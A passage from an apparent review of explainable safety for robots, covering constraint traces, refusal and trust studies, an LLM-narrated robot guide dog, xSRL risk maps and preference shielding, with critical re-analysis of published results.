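The prototype is rule-based, and Xu and colleagues demonstrate it only on a simulated sequence of events. They have not tested it with users, so it is still unknown whether the dialogue helps workers predict the robot, trust it to the right degree or intervene in time.

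### When perception or the limit is learned

On a real site, the 0.52 would probably come from a neural network. The trace would then show the comparison with 0.6, which anyone can follow, but not how the network calculated 0.52. A confidence of 0.52 also doesn't necessarily mean that the robot is right 52% of the time. To know whether it does, engineers would have to check the robot's scores against what was really there.

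The robot's claim that the forklift reduced visibility goes beyond the trace, which can show only that visibility was low and that a forklift was nearby. The robot could have given the same answer if glare had lowered the confidence just as the forklift passed. To support the claim, the software would have to estimate what the visibility would have been without the forklift.

The problem is more serious when the network is confident but wrong. Suppose it misses a crouching worker and outputs a visibility confidence of 0.9. No constraint becomes active, so the robot keeps driving, and the truthful answer based on the trace is that nothing requires it to stop. Like the shield's trees, the trace can match the robot's decision exactly and still be wrong about the world.

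Explanations can help people find such errors if the robot lets them respond. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) presents a dialogue system for a wheelchair-mounted robot arm that helps people with severe motor impairments. When a user asks why the arm can't do something, a language model matches the question to the robot's records of the objects it knows, the objects it currently detects, and the conditions each action requires. If the records wrongly list a drawer as open, the robot explains that it can't open the drawer because it is already open. The user can reply that the drawer is closed, and the software corrects the record. If the robot has failed to detect an object, it can suggest moving the wheelchair to get a better view. If that doesn't work, it adds the object to its records on the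 user's word.

On a building site, such corrections would be safe only when they make the robot more cautious, as when a worker points out a person it has missed. A worker who insists that nobody is there takes away a safeguard, and may be wrong. It would be sensible for the robot to accept a report of an extra person at once, but to look again when told that the way is clear.

The limit may also be learned, for example if a network estimates the risk of each action. The trace can then record that the estimated risk was 0.3 and the threshold 0.2, but the worker can't tell from this what to change. The software can still answer why-not and what-if questions by feeding other actions or situations into the network. However, the network will return a number even for situations unlike any in its training data, where its estimates may be unreliable. If training has built the safety into the task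 policy, there are no active constraints to record, so this kind of trace can't explain why the robot stopped or refused.

### Reasons that help people judge a robot

Nobody has tested Xu and colleagues' dialogue, but earlier experiments have tested parts of the idea. In *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020) studied answers to "why not" questions about a delivery robot that had to weigh travel time against collisions and intrusions into people's private areas. The robot planned its route from a model rather than learning it.

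The software finds alternatives worth mentioning by solving the planning problem again for each goal that the original plan could have served better. Each time, it adds a requirement, such as a shorter travel time, and keeps the best plan that meets it. A template then produces a sentence saying how much better the robot could do on one goal, how much worse it would do on another, and that it judged the gain not worth the loss. In Sukkerd and colleagues' example, the robot rejects a route that is 5 minutes shorter because it would raise the expected number of collisions by 0.4.

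Of the 106 people recruited online, 99 gave valid answers. Each participant received a list of prices, such as a dollar for every second of travel, and had to decide in three scenes whether the robot's plan was the best one at those prices. It was the best in half of the scenes, and in the rest the robot had planned with different priorities. Everyone saw the route and its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness, and 50 participants also saw the explanation.

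The explanation multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by 3.8 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1). The paper describes people as 3.8 times more likely to be right, which overstates the effect. The regression results imply the following chances of being right for a typical participant and scene.

| | The robot's plan is best | A better plan exists |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the explanation | 68% | 44% |
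| Correct with the explanation | 89% | 75% |

The figures in the right-hand column matter most for oversight. Without an explanation, people accepted an unsuitable plan 56% of the time, and they were no less confident in those scenes than in the others. The explanation reduced this over-reliance to 25%. It also raised confidence by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 4, but here people had some reason to be more confident.

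It is less clear that they understood the robot's reasoning. The explanation gave them the gains and losses of up to three other routes, and with a price list and a calculator they could work out whether one of those routes was cheaper. This is useful, but it has little to do with safety limits. Sukkerd and colleagues' robot can accept a collision in exchange for other gains, whereas Xu and colleagues' robot treats 1.5 m as a fixed limit. Users can respond to an explanation of a trade-off by disagreeing with the robot's priorities, but the right response to a fixed limit is usually to change the situation.

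A worker beside a stopped robot also needs to recognise the fault and know how to fix it. *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (2021) tested whether explanations help with this. Its 45 participants, recruited online, watched simulated robots fail, first in kitchens and then in 12 office scenes. In the office scenes, some participants got no explanation, some got one written by the researchers, and some got one generated by a trained model. Explanations helped people identify both the failure and its solution, and the model's worked about as well as the researchers'. After exclusions, only 12 to 15 people remained in each group, so the study could easily have missed small differences between the two kinds of explanation.

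### Refusals and intrusions

Other experiments measure trust. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot declined to help with a fire. Half of the players read only "I'm busy." The others read that it had to help someone leave the building first. In both versions, the robot was helping an evacuee where the player couldn't see it, and it came back after 30 seconds.

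| Average trust (1 to 10) | "I'm busy" | With a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Just after it | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| At the end of the game | 6.21 | 7.89 |

Giving a reason did little to limit the initial loss of trust. Its benefit came later, as the robot went back to helping, and by the end the difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.026). A longer trust questionnaire, filled in before and after the game, showed a less clear benefit. Scores fell by 6.4 points without the reason and by 5.8 with it. Webb and colleagues stress that only the larger fall was statistically significant, but the two falls are too similar to be much evidence that the explanation worked.

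Some of the benefit may have come from politeness, since "I'm busy" is a curt message to read during a fire. The players also couldn't check whether the evacuee existed, so an invented one would presumably have restored their trust just as well. The experiment didn't measure reliance, because some fires could only be put out with the robot's help. Its robot refused because of its priorities, whereas Xu and colleagues' robot refuses because of a safety limit, and people may judge that differently.

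*Trustworthy Conflict Resolution in Human-Robot Interactions* (Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid, 2025) reports a study of a robot that breaks a limit. Twenty people sat doing puzzles inside a line of red tape, about a metre away from them, which the researchers had told them no robot should cross. Pepper, a child-sized humanoid robot that a researcher controlled remotely, then needed to come closer to "scan" the puzzle. Each person experienced four versions, in which the robot either asked permission to cross or crossed without asking, and either explained why it needed to cross or didn't.

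Asking made a large difference to trust (p < 0.001), but explaining made no significant difference (p = 0.49), even though the trust score included questions on whether the robot's behaviour was understandable and its explanation helpful. Twenty people are too few to rule out a modest effect of explaining. However, adding a reason when the robot asked first, where an effect seemed most likely, left trust almost unchanged.

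In the interviews, several participants objected to the timing of the explanation. The robot that crossed without asking gave its reason only after it was over the line, and one person said it should explain before crossing or not at all. Another was offended and hesitated to show the robot the puzzle. The software in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) would address the complaint about timing. It keeps a list of the actions that a user expects to follow one another, and explains any action that isn't on the list before doing it. It then adds that action to the list, assuming it will no longer surprise anyone. This assumption is doubtful for safety stops, because two stops may look the same but have different causes.

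The construction robot cannot simply copy Pepper's polite behaviour, because it has to stop when a worker is too close, whether or not anyone agrees. But it can give people a say in what happens next, as it does when the worker offers to guide it past the forklift. Welzel and colleagues' results suggest that this might increase trust more than giving the reason for the stop.

### A guide dog that talks

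In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, Young, Lian and colleagues (2026) used a language model to explain the movements of a four-legged robot guide dog. A camera and object detector supply the type, distance and position of nearby objects. The navigation software supplies the planned path as text, such as a distance forward and then a left turn. Every two or three seconds, the language model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, turns this information into a spoken comment of at most eight words. The comment might be that there is a chair on the left and the robot is moving right.

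Twelve people each followed the robot along a hallway six times. Two were blind or visually impaired, and the rest wore eye masks. They heard comments based on obstacles alone, comments based on obstacles and the planned path, or more frequent comments that also drew on a longer camera history. Satisfaction averaged 3.30, 3.74 and 3.26 out of 5 respectively. After statistical correction, only the difference between the second and third versions was significant. Trust followed a similar pattern, but no pairwise difference was significant after correction.

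Satisfaction and trust correlated at 0.95. Young and colleagues take this to mean that better explanations are critical for increasing trust, but a correlation this high may mean that both questionnaires measured the same general impression of the robot. The experiment also had no version without comments, so it can't show whether the comments helped at all.

It does show that people can trust a system that makes mistakes. The system sometimes announced a turn that wasn't there. Its object detector couldn't see walls or support beams, and some participants had minor collisions with them. Yet both visually impaired participants praised how definite the comments sounded, and one said that the robot "wasn't guessing". The language model produced that tone without any measure of how reliable the camera was, so conversational explanations could easily encourage over-reliance.

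### Checking the words against the robot

The guide dog's comments can be unfaithful even when every word is true. The language model has information about a chair on the left and a bend to the right in the path, but no record of why the navigation software chose that path. The path might have bent right even without the chair. Putting the two facts in one sentence suggests that the chair caused the bend, so a listener may expect the robot to go straight on once someone has moved the chair.

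The model can also add things that are not in its input. In one sample comment, the version without path information told the user to continue forward "safely", although it had received only a list of detected objects. The model doesn't follow its instructions exactly either. Of the paper's three sample comments, two exceed the word limit at nine words, and two give distances in metres instead of "close", "near" or "far". These errors are harmless, but a model that exceeds a word limit could also fail to follow an instruction not to speculate. Timing is another source of error, because a user walking slowly at 0.8 m/s covers 2.4 m in the three seconds between comments.

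Young and colleagues mention the false turns as a limitation but don't count them, and they never compared the comments with the navigation software's actual reasons. The guide dog can be wrong about both the world and its own reasons. Xu and colleagues' robot can also be wrong about the world, but it can hardly be wrong about its own reasons as long as it sticks to its trace.

A robot that keeps a trace could still use a language model to answer questions. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a model without access to the robot's logs may make up its answers. One remedy, used in Besch and colleagues' assistive arm, is to let the model interpret the question but take the answer from the robot's records. Software could also check that the constraint and the numbers in each sentence match the trace before the robot speaks, but only if the reason was recorded.

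Explanations in those cases can be tested without looking inside the software. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what a system will do in similar situations. It argues that language models' explanations of their own answers pass this test, but the guide dog's language model explains the decisions of a separate program, so the result does not apply to the guide dog.

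A robot that produces its reasons and movements with the same model can still give reasons that didn't determine its movements. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) examined a driving model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. They compared the model on 200 samples before and after further training that rewarded accurate driving. Its paths often improved even where a human judge found its reasoning no better, or even worse. Foutter and colleagues also point out that checking whether the reasoning agrees with the action isn't enough to show that one led to the other, because a model can write a consistent justification for a decision it reached in some other way.

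They suggest changing the scene instead. If a car changes lane and gives a fallen tree as the reason, it should stay in its lane when someone edits the tree out of the picture. The guide dog would be easy to test this way. Researchers could take away the chair, run the navigation software again and see whether the path still bends right. They could also test the construction robot's claim about the forklift, which is the only part of its answer that the trace doesn't support.

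## A map of robot behaviour labelled with task value and risk

A robot that learned caution through training has no record of active constraints that could explain its actions. But researchers can watch what it does and estimate how much reward and danger each action leads to. *xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) puts both estimates on a map of the robot's behaviour. The map is a global explanation because it covers the robot's whole path to its goal, while the two estimates for a single moment are a local explanation. The aim is to show users whether the robot is doing something to finish its task or to stay safe.

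### Two estimates for a finished policy

The software starts from a policy that has finished training and does not look inside it. It records the robot's states, actions, rewards and costs, and trains two new networks on the recordings. These networks, called critics, estimate

$$Q_{\text{task}}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t'=t}^{T}\gamma_{\text{task}}^{\,t'-t}\,r_{t'}\Big],$$

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t'=t}^{T}\gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,t'-t}\,c_{t'}\Big].$$

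Here s and a are the state and action at time t, t′ counts the steps from t to the end of the run, T, and 𝔼 is the average when the robot keeps following its policy π. The discount factors γ lie between 0 and 1 and make later steps count for less. The first estimate is an ordinary Q-value, and the second is its counterpart for cost.

Each critic learns by comparing its estimates for consecutive steps. The risk estimate for one step should equal the cost recorded at that step plus the discounted estimate for the next, so training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the two sides. Shefin and colleagues print this formula without the recorded cost. This is presumably a mistake, because without that term a critic that always output zero would fit perfectly.

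Q_risk is the risk of an action if the robot carries on as usual afterwards. The risk behind Rieder and colleagues' decision trees instead assumes the safest possible behaviour after the action. Q_risk is closer to what most people mean by "risk", but it is only a critic's estimate and can be wrong.

Shefin and colleagues describe Q_risk as a probability. A collision ends the run in their tests, so Q_risk is the probability of a collision if a collision counts as 1 and γ is 1. If γ is 0.9, a collision that is certain to happen in seven steps has a Q_risk of 0.48, almost the same as a 50% chance of an immediate collision. An operator has time to steer the robot away in the first case but hardly any in the second, and can't tell from Q_risk which case it is.

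### From thousands of situations to a readable map

A moving robot is almost never in exactly the same state twice, so a map of every state would be useless to a person. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) introduced a map that groups similar states. Each group is a node, and arrows between nodes show the robot's actions, each with the probability of moving from one group to the next. *CAPS* (McCalmon, Le and colleagues, 2022) added descriptions of the nodes in words, which the earlier map lacked, and xSRL builds on the CAPS version.

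In CAPS, the user writes simple statements about the robot's surroundings, such as "the car is moving fast". The software records up to 500 steps of the robot's behaviour. To group these steps, it scatters artificial data points evenly among the real ones and trains a decision tree to tell the two apart. The leaves of the tree enclose the regions where real points lie close together, and each region becomes a node in the map.

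A taller tree gives more nodes and a more accurate map, but the map is harder to read. The software therefore picks the height that minimises the sum of the error in the value the map predicts for each group of states, the uncertainty about which action the robot takes in each group, and a penalty for every node.

Finally, the software labels each node with the statements that are true of a large enough share of its states. It joins statements with "or" if they can't both be true, and with "and" if they usually occur together.

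In the standard test called Mountain Car, for example, a car in a valley has too little power to drive straight up the hill to its goal. The map shows the car rocking back and forth at the bottom until it is high on the left slope, where it stops accelerating and coasts across. Few people would guess this, so it is a good test of an explanation. McCalmon and colleagues showed online workers one moment from a run and asked them to find it on a map. They then revealed the right place and asked the workers to predict the car's next action.

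| Explanation | Answers | Right place on the map | Right next action | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | – | 3% | – |
| Topin and Veloso's map | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| An earlier map with pictures | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

The car has only three actions, so guessing would be right about 33% of the time. People without a map did far worse than that because the intuitive answer is wrong. CAPS beat each alternative by a margin that chance is very unlikely to explain (p < 0.001). The paper's summary reports 80% for CAPS against 10%, but those figures cover only the 20 people in each group who took longest.

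Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023) presented a later version in *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*, which added the probability of failure to each node. Students read this number correctly 94% of the time in one simulation and 98% in another. The effect on confidence is less clear. The paper's summary reports that confidence rose for 68.2% of users, but its tables show a rise for only 29% in the first simulation and 48% in the second.

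### What xSRL adds to the map

xSRL puts the average Q_task and Q_risk of each group of states on its node. Averages can hide what a user most needs to know. Suppose a node covers ten recorded states of the hospital delivery robot, nine with a risk of 0.02 and one, at a blind corner, with a risk of 0.6. The map shows a risk of 0.078. A situation that never arose in the recordings isn't on the map at all.

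The map also marks each arrow as a "task decision" or a "safety decision". This works only if the robot has a separate safety policy. In Shefin and colleagues' set-up, that policy takes over whenever the Q_risk of the task policy's chosen action is above a threshold. For each group of states, the software finds which policy made most of the decisions and marks the arrow accordingly.

These marks could be the most useful part of the map for an operator. When the linen robot suddenly backs away, "safety decision" is enough of an explanation. But the map marks each action by majority, so if the safety policy made four of the ten decisions at a node, the action appears as a task decision. A well-trained robot should need its safety policy only occasionally, so the marks probably leave out many of the moments that puzzle people.

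If training has combined task and safety in one policy, there is nothing to count and the arrows have no marks. The user still has the task value and the risk, and has to work out from them whether the task or safety took priority.

### How well the map fits the robot

Shefin and colleagues measured fidelity as the share of the robot's actions that the map predicted correctly. This measure is common, and a more recent method, *ReShap* (2026), also uses it. They also checked how often the map identified the right policy, and how far its two estimates were from the values for the robot's actual policy. The robot was simulated and had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. In some runs, an attack by software made it take harmful actions at risky moments. Each row averages the results for five maps, tested over about 2,000 steps.

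| Robot | Actions matched | Right policy named | Error in risk | Error in task value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety policy | 63.4% | – | 44.5% | 30.4% |
| No safety policy, under attack | 42.8% | – | 43.1% | 39.2% |
| Separate safety policy (AdvExRL) | 34.3% | 59.2% | 33.2% | 32.6% |
| Separate safety policy (RRL-MF) | 31.7% | 94.7% | 48.4% | 27.4% |
| Task and safety trained together (SQRL) | 32.4% | – | 62.8% | 25.6% |

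AdvExRL's safety policy learned to behave as differently as possible from a policy that seeks out danger, while RRL-MF's learned from expert demonstrations.

These are poor results for a safety explanation. The map predicted the unprotected robot's action less than two-thirds of the time. It is supposed to explain the caution of the three safer robots, but it predicted each one's action only about a third of the time. It is hard to know how much better this is than guessing. The robot can move in any direction, so the comparison presumably groups movements into a few broad directions. If there were four, random guesses would match 25% of the time.

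According to the paper's introduction, the maps have "less than 33.5% error in risk estimation, even under adversarial attacks". Only AdvExRL's map has an error that low. The other maps, including the one for the robot under attack without a safety policy, have errors between 43.1% and 62.8%.

The figures for naming the right policy also need care. There are only two policies, so AdvExRL's 59.2% is not much better than chance. Shefin and colleagues attribute RRL-MF's 94.7% to the task policy having taken most of the actions. If it took 95% of them, a map that labelled every arrow "task decision" would score 95% without giving the user any useful information.

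Even a map with high fidelity might not help anyone. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, observe that using fidelity scores means equating understanding with having a simpler model that gives similar results. They propose testing instead whether an explanation helps a coding agent repair a deliberately broken policy, but have not yet done so. Developers can also use the xSRL map to find and patch weaknesses in a policy, but end users can't, and they depend on being able to predict the robot.

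### What 270 people understood

Shefin and colleagues did test prediction. They recruited 270 people, some from among the students at their university and the rest through an online platform, and put 30 in each of nine conditions. Each condition paired one of the three safer robots with one of three kinds of explanation: the two numbers at the riskiest moments, the map without numbers, or the full xSRL map. Participants first watched the simulated robot succeed, then fail under attack, then succeed under attack with its safety training or policy in place.

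They answered three questions about the robot with and without this protection: what it would probably do in a high-risk state, why it chose that action (to reach the goal, to avoid a risky area, or because of an attack), and whether it would reach the goal safely. The table gives the share of correct answers. Gyevnar and Towers recommend this kind of objective test.

| Explanation | Unsafe robots | Safe robots |
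|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| Map only | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| Full xSRL map | 60.4% | 77.4% |

The study offers no good evidence that adding the numbers to the map helped, although the paper concludes that the combination works best. For unsafe robots, where a user most needs to notice a problem, the map with numbers did no better than the plain one. For safe robots it scored 3.7 percentage points higher (10 more correct answers out of 270). The paper reports no significance tests. If every answer were independent, the 95% confidence interval for this difference would run from about −4 to 11 points, and the true interval is probably wider because each person gave three answers.

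The evidence is better that a map helps more than numbers alone. With unsafe robots the difference was 12 points, and a similar calculation gives an interval of about 4 to 21. But other work suggests that the order can reverse. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked people to work out what different agents prioritised, such as speed or staying in the right-hand lane. Some participants saw a summary of important moments, and some saw bars showing how much of each kind of reward the agent expected from an action. The bars, which are a local explanation, helped more than the summary. Combining the two helped further only when the agents' priorities were nearly the same.

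The two studies can both be right because they addressed different questions. Bars with names like "speeding up" make an agent's priorities almost explicit, whereas two numbers at one dangerous moment reveal little about whether a robot will reach its goal. The bars also came from values that the agents used to choose actions, while xSRL's numbers come from critics that may be wrong.

It is also unclear how much any of xSRL's explanations helped, because every group received one. The paper doesn't give chance levels either. Guessing would give about 36% overall if the first question had four possible answers, since the question about reasons has three and the one about success has two. People who had just watched the robot crash or succeed could probably do better than that without any explanation.

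*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) reports a study with a stronger design. Participants predicted an agent's next action, read an explanation, then predicted again. The odds of a correct prediction were 4 to 18 times higher with the paper's explanations than with none or with either of two simpler kinds, and all three differences were significant.

### Picking the safer robot

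The last question comes closest to oversight. Participants saw two robots under the same attack and had to pick the safer one. Only one of the robots was protected. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Explanation | AdvExRL | RRL-MF | SQRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 40% | 93% | 77% |
| Map only | 83% | 90% | 80% |
| Full xSRL map | 70% | 90% | 83% |

For AdvExRL, 70% of people with the full map chose correctly, compared with 83% of those with the plain map. The difference is four people in groups of 30, so it may be chance, but it doesn't support the claim that more information is better. Across all three robots, the figures were 81% with the full map and 84% with the plain one. Shefin and colleagues suggest that the maps did well here because they showed whether the robot reached its goal. If so, participants relied on seeing the outcome, which an operator who has to step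 in beforehand can't do.

The 40% is odd because the same 30 people correctly answered 74% of the questions about the protected AdvExRL robot, the best result for any robot with numbers only, yet most of them picked the wrong robot as the safer one. Evidently, people who can predict what a robot will do can't always judge how safe it is compared with another.

The paper treats the answers to the three earlier questions as a measure of trust, but those questions tested understanding. People also rated their confidence in their choice of robot, which isn't the same as trusting the robot. No one had to stop or override a robot, so the study didn't test whether people would intervene correctly.

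### Is a separate safety policy easier to understand?

Shefin and colleagues recommend keeping safety in a separate policy, partly because they found that robots designed this way were easier to understand. They base this finding on the share of correct answers about each protected robot.

| Explanation | AdvExRL (separate) | RRL-MF (separate) | SQRL (trained together) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 74.4% | 68.8% | 63.3% |
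| Map only | 80.0% | 40.2% | 73.3% |
| Full xSRL map | 81.1% | 78.9% | 72.2% |

The 40.2% is almost certainly a misprint. Thirty people answered three questions each, and no whole number of correct answers out of 90 gives 40.2%. The paper's average of 73.7% for the plain map implies that the figure should be 67.8%, or 61 correct answers.

With that correction, people were right 78.5% of the time about AdvExRL, 71.9% about RRL-MF and 69.6% about SQRL. Accuracy for the two robots with separate policies together was 5.6 points higher than for SQRL, with an interval from roughly −1 to 12 if the answers were independent. Most of that advantage comes from AdvExRL. With the plain map, people were right less often about RRL-MF than about SQRL.

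The robots also differed in how much the attack affected them, not only in whether they had a separate safety policy. AdvExRL was the least affected, and a robot that reliably avoids trouble is easier to predict however its software is designed. To isolate the effect of a separate safety policy, researchers would need to compare robots that behave alike, some with such a policy and some without.

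One pattern does fit the claim. Adding numbers and marks to the plain map raised accuracy from 73.9% to 80.0% for the two robots with separate policies, but didn't raise it for SQRL, whose map had no marks. However, nearly all of the gain came from RRL-MF, whose safety policy rarely acted. People may have learned from its arrows that the answer to "why" was usually "to reach the goal". A stronger argument for separate safety policies than this experiment is that the robot can report when its safety policy acts.

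### Numbers that lay people can use

xSRL's numbers may also have done badly because of their form. Participants had to make sense of Q-values, although the researchers explained these in everyday language. Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, had already compared Q-values with a more familiar number, the probability of success.

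They recruited 228 people online and analysed the answers of 183, after excluding those who finished in under five minutes. Participants saw robots act in four settings: a grid-shaped island, a simulated set of rooms, a simulated arm that sorted objects, and a real humanoid robot. After each action the robot gave a reason. In one case, it said it had turned right either because this had "a Q-value of 0.621" or because this had an 89.7% probability of reaching the table. Participants rated how useful each reason was, from 0 to 10.

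| Self-rated knowledge of machine learning | Q-value | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| Low (84 people) | 1.94 | 7.56 |
| High (22 people) | 7.33 | 8.36 |

Cruz and colleagues tested whether each rating differed from 5, the middle of the scale, not whether the two kinds of explanation differed from each other. The gap for lay people is so large that the missing test hardly matters. Lay people also rated contrastive explanations, which included the probability for an action the robot had not taken, slightly higher than the reason on its own (7.88 against 7.25). Experts slightly preferred the reason on its own.

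All of this is about what people liked. Nobody had to predict the robot's next action, and a lay person could rate "89.7%" as useful without knowing whether it was true. Some of the percentages came from a formula that converts the Q-value directly:

$$\hat{P}=\tfrac{1}{2}\log_{10}\frac{Q(s,a)}{R}+1,$$

where R is the total reward for finishing the task and the software limits the result to between 0 and 1. With an R of 1, a Q-value of 0.621 gives 89.7%. The two explanations can thus contain the same information, and the one that people find much more useful can also mislead them more. Take a robot that is certain to reach its goal in 22 steps, with a reward of 1 only at the end and a discount factor of 0.9. Its Q-value is about 0.1, which the formula turns into a 50% chance of success.

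The equivalent for safety would be to convert Q_risk into a "chance of collision", and the same error would make a distant but certain collision look unlikely. Cruz and colleagues describe a better method, though they didn't use it for the explanations that people rated. It trains a separate estimate on whether each run succeeded, with no discount for distance. An xSRL risk critic with γ set to 1 would do the same for collisions, and its output would estimate the probability that users are likely to think they are reading.

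## A navigation robot that follows preferences and explains its changes

An explanation doesn't change what a robot does, so a user who wanted something else still doesn't get it. Another way to make a robot easier to understand is to let the user decide part of what it does. Angelopoulos, Mangiacapra and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Transparency of Reinforcement Learning using Shielding for Human Preferences and Explanations*, combined the two ideas in a robot that learns to cross a grid. Their shield keeps the robot safe, steers it towards the user's preferences, and triggers an explanation when it changes an action. The journal version, *What is behind the curtain?* (Angelopoulos, Mangiacapra and colleagues, 2025), calls the method Preference Shielding and reports the same main results, including that explanations alone did not make the robot seem more transparent.

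### How the shield chooses an action

The robot learns while the user watches. At each step its learning software proposes an action, and the shield then does the following:

1. It lists the actions that don't lead to an unsafe state.
2. If the proposed action isn't on the list, it substitutes a random action that is.
3. It looks up the user's preferred action for the present state. If that action is safe and its Q-value is at least as high as that of the action selected so far, the preferred action replaces it.
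4. If the final action differs from the one the software first proposed, the robot gives a contrastive explanation, saying what would have happened if it had taken the other action.

Suppose the user has asked the robot to keep to the north of the grid. In the robot's current cell, moving north has a Q-value of 0.5, east 0.8, south 0.3 and west 0.2. The table shows four possible outcomes.

| First proposal | What the shield finds | What the robot does | What it explains |
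|---|---|---|---|
| East | East and north are safe, but north has a lower value | Moves east | Nothing |
| South | South and north are safe, and north has a higher value | Moves north | Why north and not south |
| East | East is unsafe, the random substitute is west, and north is safe with a higher value than west | Moves north | Why north and not east |
| East | East and north are both unsafe, and the random substitute is west | Moves west | Why west and not east |

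The order of the steps protects the user, because no preference can make the robot take an action that the shield classifies as unsafe. The explanations are less well designed. In the first and last rows, the robot doesn't go north when asked, and the user will want to know why. In the first row it gives no explanation, and in the last it compares west with east, a move the user never saw or requested. There is also no real reason for going west, since the shield picked that direction at random.

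Angelopoulos and colleagues write that the robot also explains itself when it can't follow a preference. Their published algorithm doesn't do this, because it checks only whether the final action differs from the first proposal.

Preferences have less influence once the robot has finished learning. It then normally proposes the action with the highest Q-value, so the preferred action can replace that one only if the two are tied or the highest-valued action is unsafe. Ties are common on a grid, where many routes have the same length. Early in training, the robot has not yet learned which actions are better, so it can follow the preference more often. This probably explains why preferences affected how fast the robot collected reward. Asking it to go north or pass obstacles clockwise sped this up, because those routes suited the goal, while asking for south or anticlockwise slowed it down.

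### Four versions of the robot

The experiment took place at the University of Naples Federico II with 26 people, aged 18 to 49. Participants placed the obstacles and the goal on the grid and told the robot which of the four preferences they had. They then saw, in random order, a robot that followed their preference and explained its changes, one that only followed the preference, one that only gave explanations, and one that did neither. Participants had to state a preference every time, even when the robot would ignore it.

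Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood why the robot moved as it did (legibility), how well they understood what it would do next (predictability), and how closely its behaviour matched their expectations (which the paper calls *expectability*). The researchers combined these ratings into an overall transparency score. Participants also rated how safe and comfortable they would feel with the robot in future, and how reliable they thought it would be.

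The robot with both features did best. The table gives the p-values for its advantage over each of the other robots, and a dash means the paper reports no significant difference.

| Rating | Against neither | Against explanations only | Against preferences only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legibility | 0.004 | 0.001 | – |
| Predictability | 0.009 | 0.002 | – |
| Expectability | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.037 |
| Overall transparency | 0.002 | < 0.001 | 0.036 |
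| Felt safety | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.007 |
| Comfort | < 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.039 |
| Reliability | 0.020 | – | – |

These results come from Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, which compare each person's ratings of two robots. For overall transparency, z was −3.138 against the robot with neither feature, −3.398 against the one with explanations only and −2.093 against the one with preferences only. The paper reports p < 0.001 for the first felt-safety comparison, but its z of −3.019 corresponds to p = 0.003.

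The researchers had predicted that explanations would make a robot seem more transparent, even if it ignored preferences. They didn't, and none of the ratings in the table differed significantly between the robot that only gave explanations and the one that neither explained nor followed preferences. The robot that only followed preferences differed significantly from the one that did neither only on comfort (p = 0.036), but it was rated higher than the robot that only gave explanations on legibility (p = 0.017) and overall transparency (p = 0.030).

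The experiment did not show that explanations alone help, but it had too few participants to rule out a moderate benefit. Angelopoulos and colleagues chose their sample size to detect an effect of 0.25 standard deviations with 85% power, but comparing two versions of the robot would take about 145 people at that standard. With 26, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.6 standard deviations or larger.

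### Why explaining might not have helped

Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest that people feel disregarded when a robot explains itself but ignores their preferences, and that this lowered the robot's transparency ratings. Their best evidence comes from a separate questionnaire about how participants saw the robot. The robot that only gave explanations scored lower on sociability than the one that neither explained itself nor followed preferences (p < 0.001). They also describe the explanation-only robot as showing more agency, which might have made it seem wilful, but they report no significant difference in agency between these two robots.

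Feeling ignored can't be the whole reason, because the silent robot ignored people too. The explanation itself must have made things worse, perhaps by showing that the robot had considered its options and still not done what the person asked. A study of household robots supports only the part about feeling ignored. In *REX*, Lee, Praveena and Mutlu (2024) had 162 people read about robots that couldn't carry out a request, for example because another household member had forbidden it. One participant wrote that a robot that did nothing made the user feel "disregarded", but that robot gave no explanation.

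A simpler possibility is that the explanations didn't address what people wanted to know. Someone who asks the robot to go north and sees it go west learns little from hearing why it didn't go east. In the firefighting game described by Webb and colleagues, the robot did respond to the player's request, by saying that someone else needed help first. Ratings of the robot's integrity and teamwork rose over the game among players who got this reason, and fell among those who read only "I'm busy." So a robot can refuse a request and explain why without lowering people's opinion of it, although this one did come back to help.

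Lee and colleagues also found that people's ratings depended on what the explanation said. In three of their versions, the robot did something close to the request, such as putting the groceries on the table when the counter was off limits. When it named only the type of conflict, 58% of responses called the explanation helpful. This rose to 83% when it gave the reason for the conflict, and to 93% when it also gave the reason for its alternative. The share who thought the alternative appropriate rose too, from 48% to 68% and then 77%. Trust was significantly higher with either of the fuller explanations than with the one that named only the type of conflict. These measures are all self-reported, but the robot's action stayed the same while the explanation changed, so explanations can improve ratings even when a robot departs from a request.

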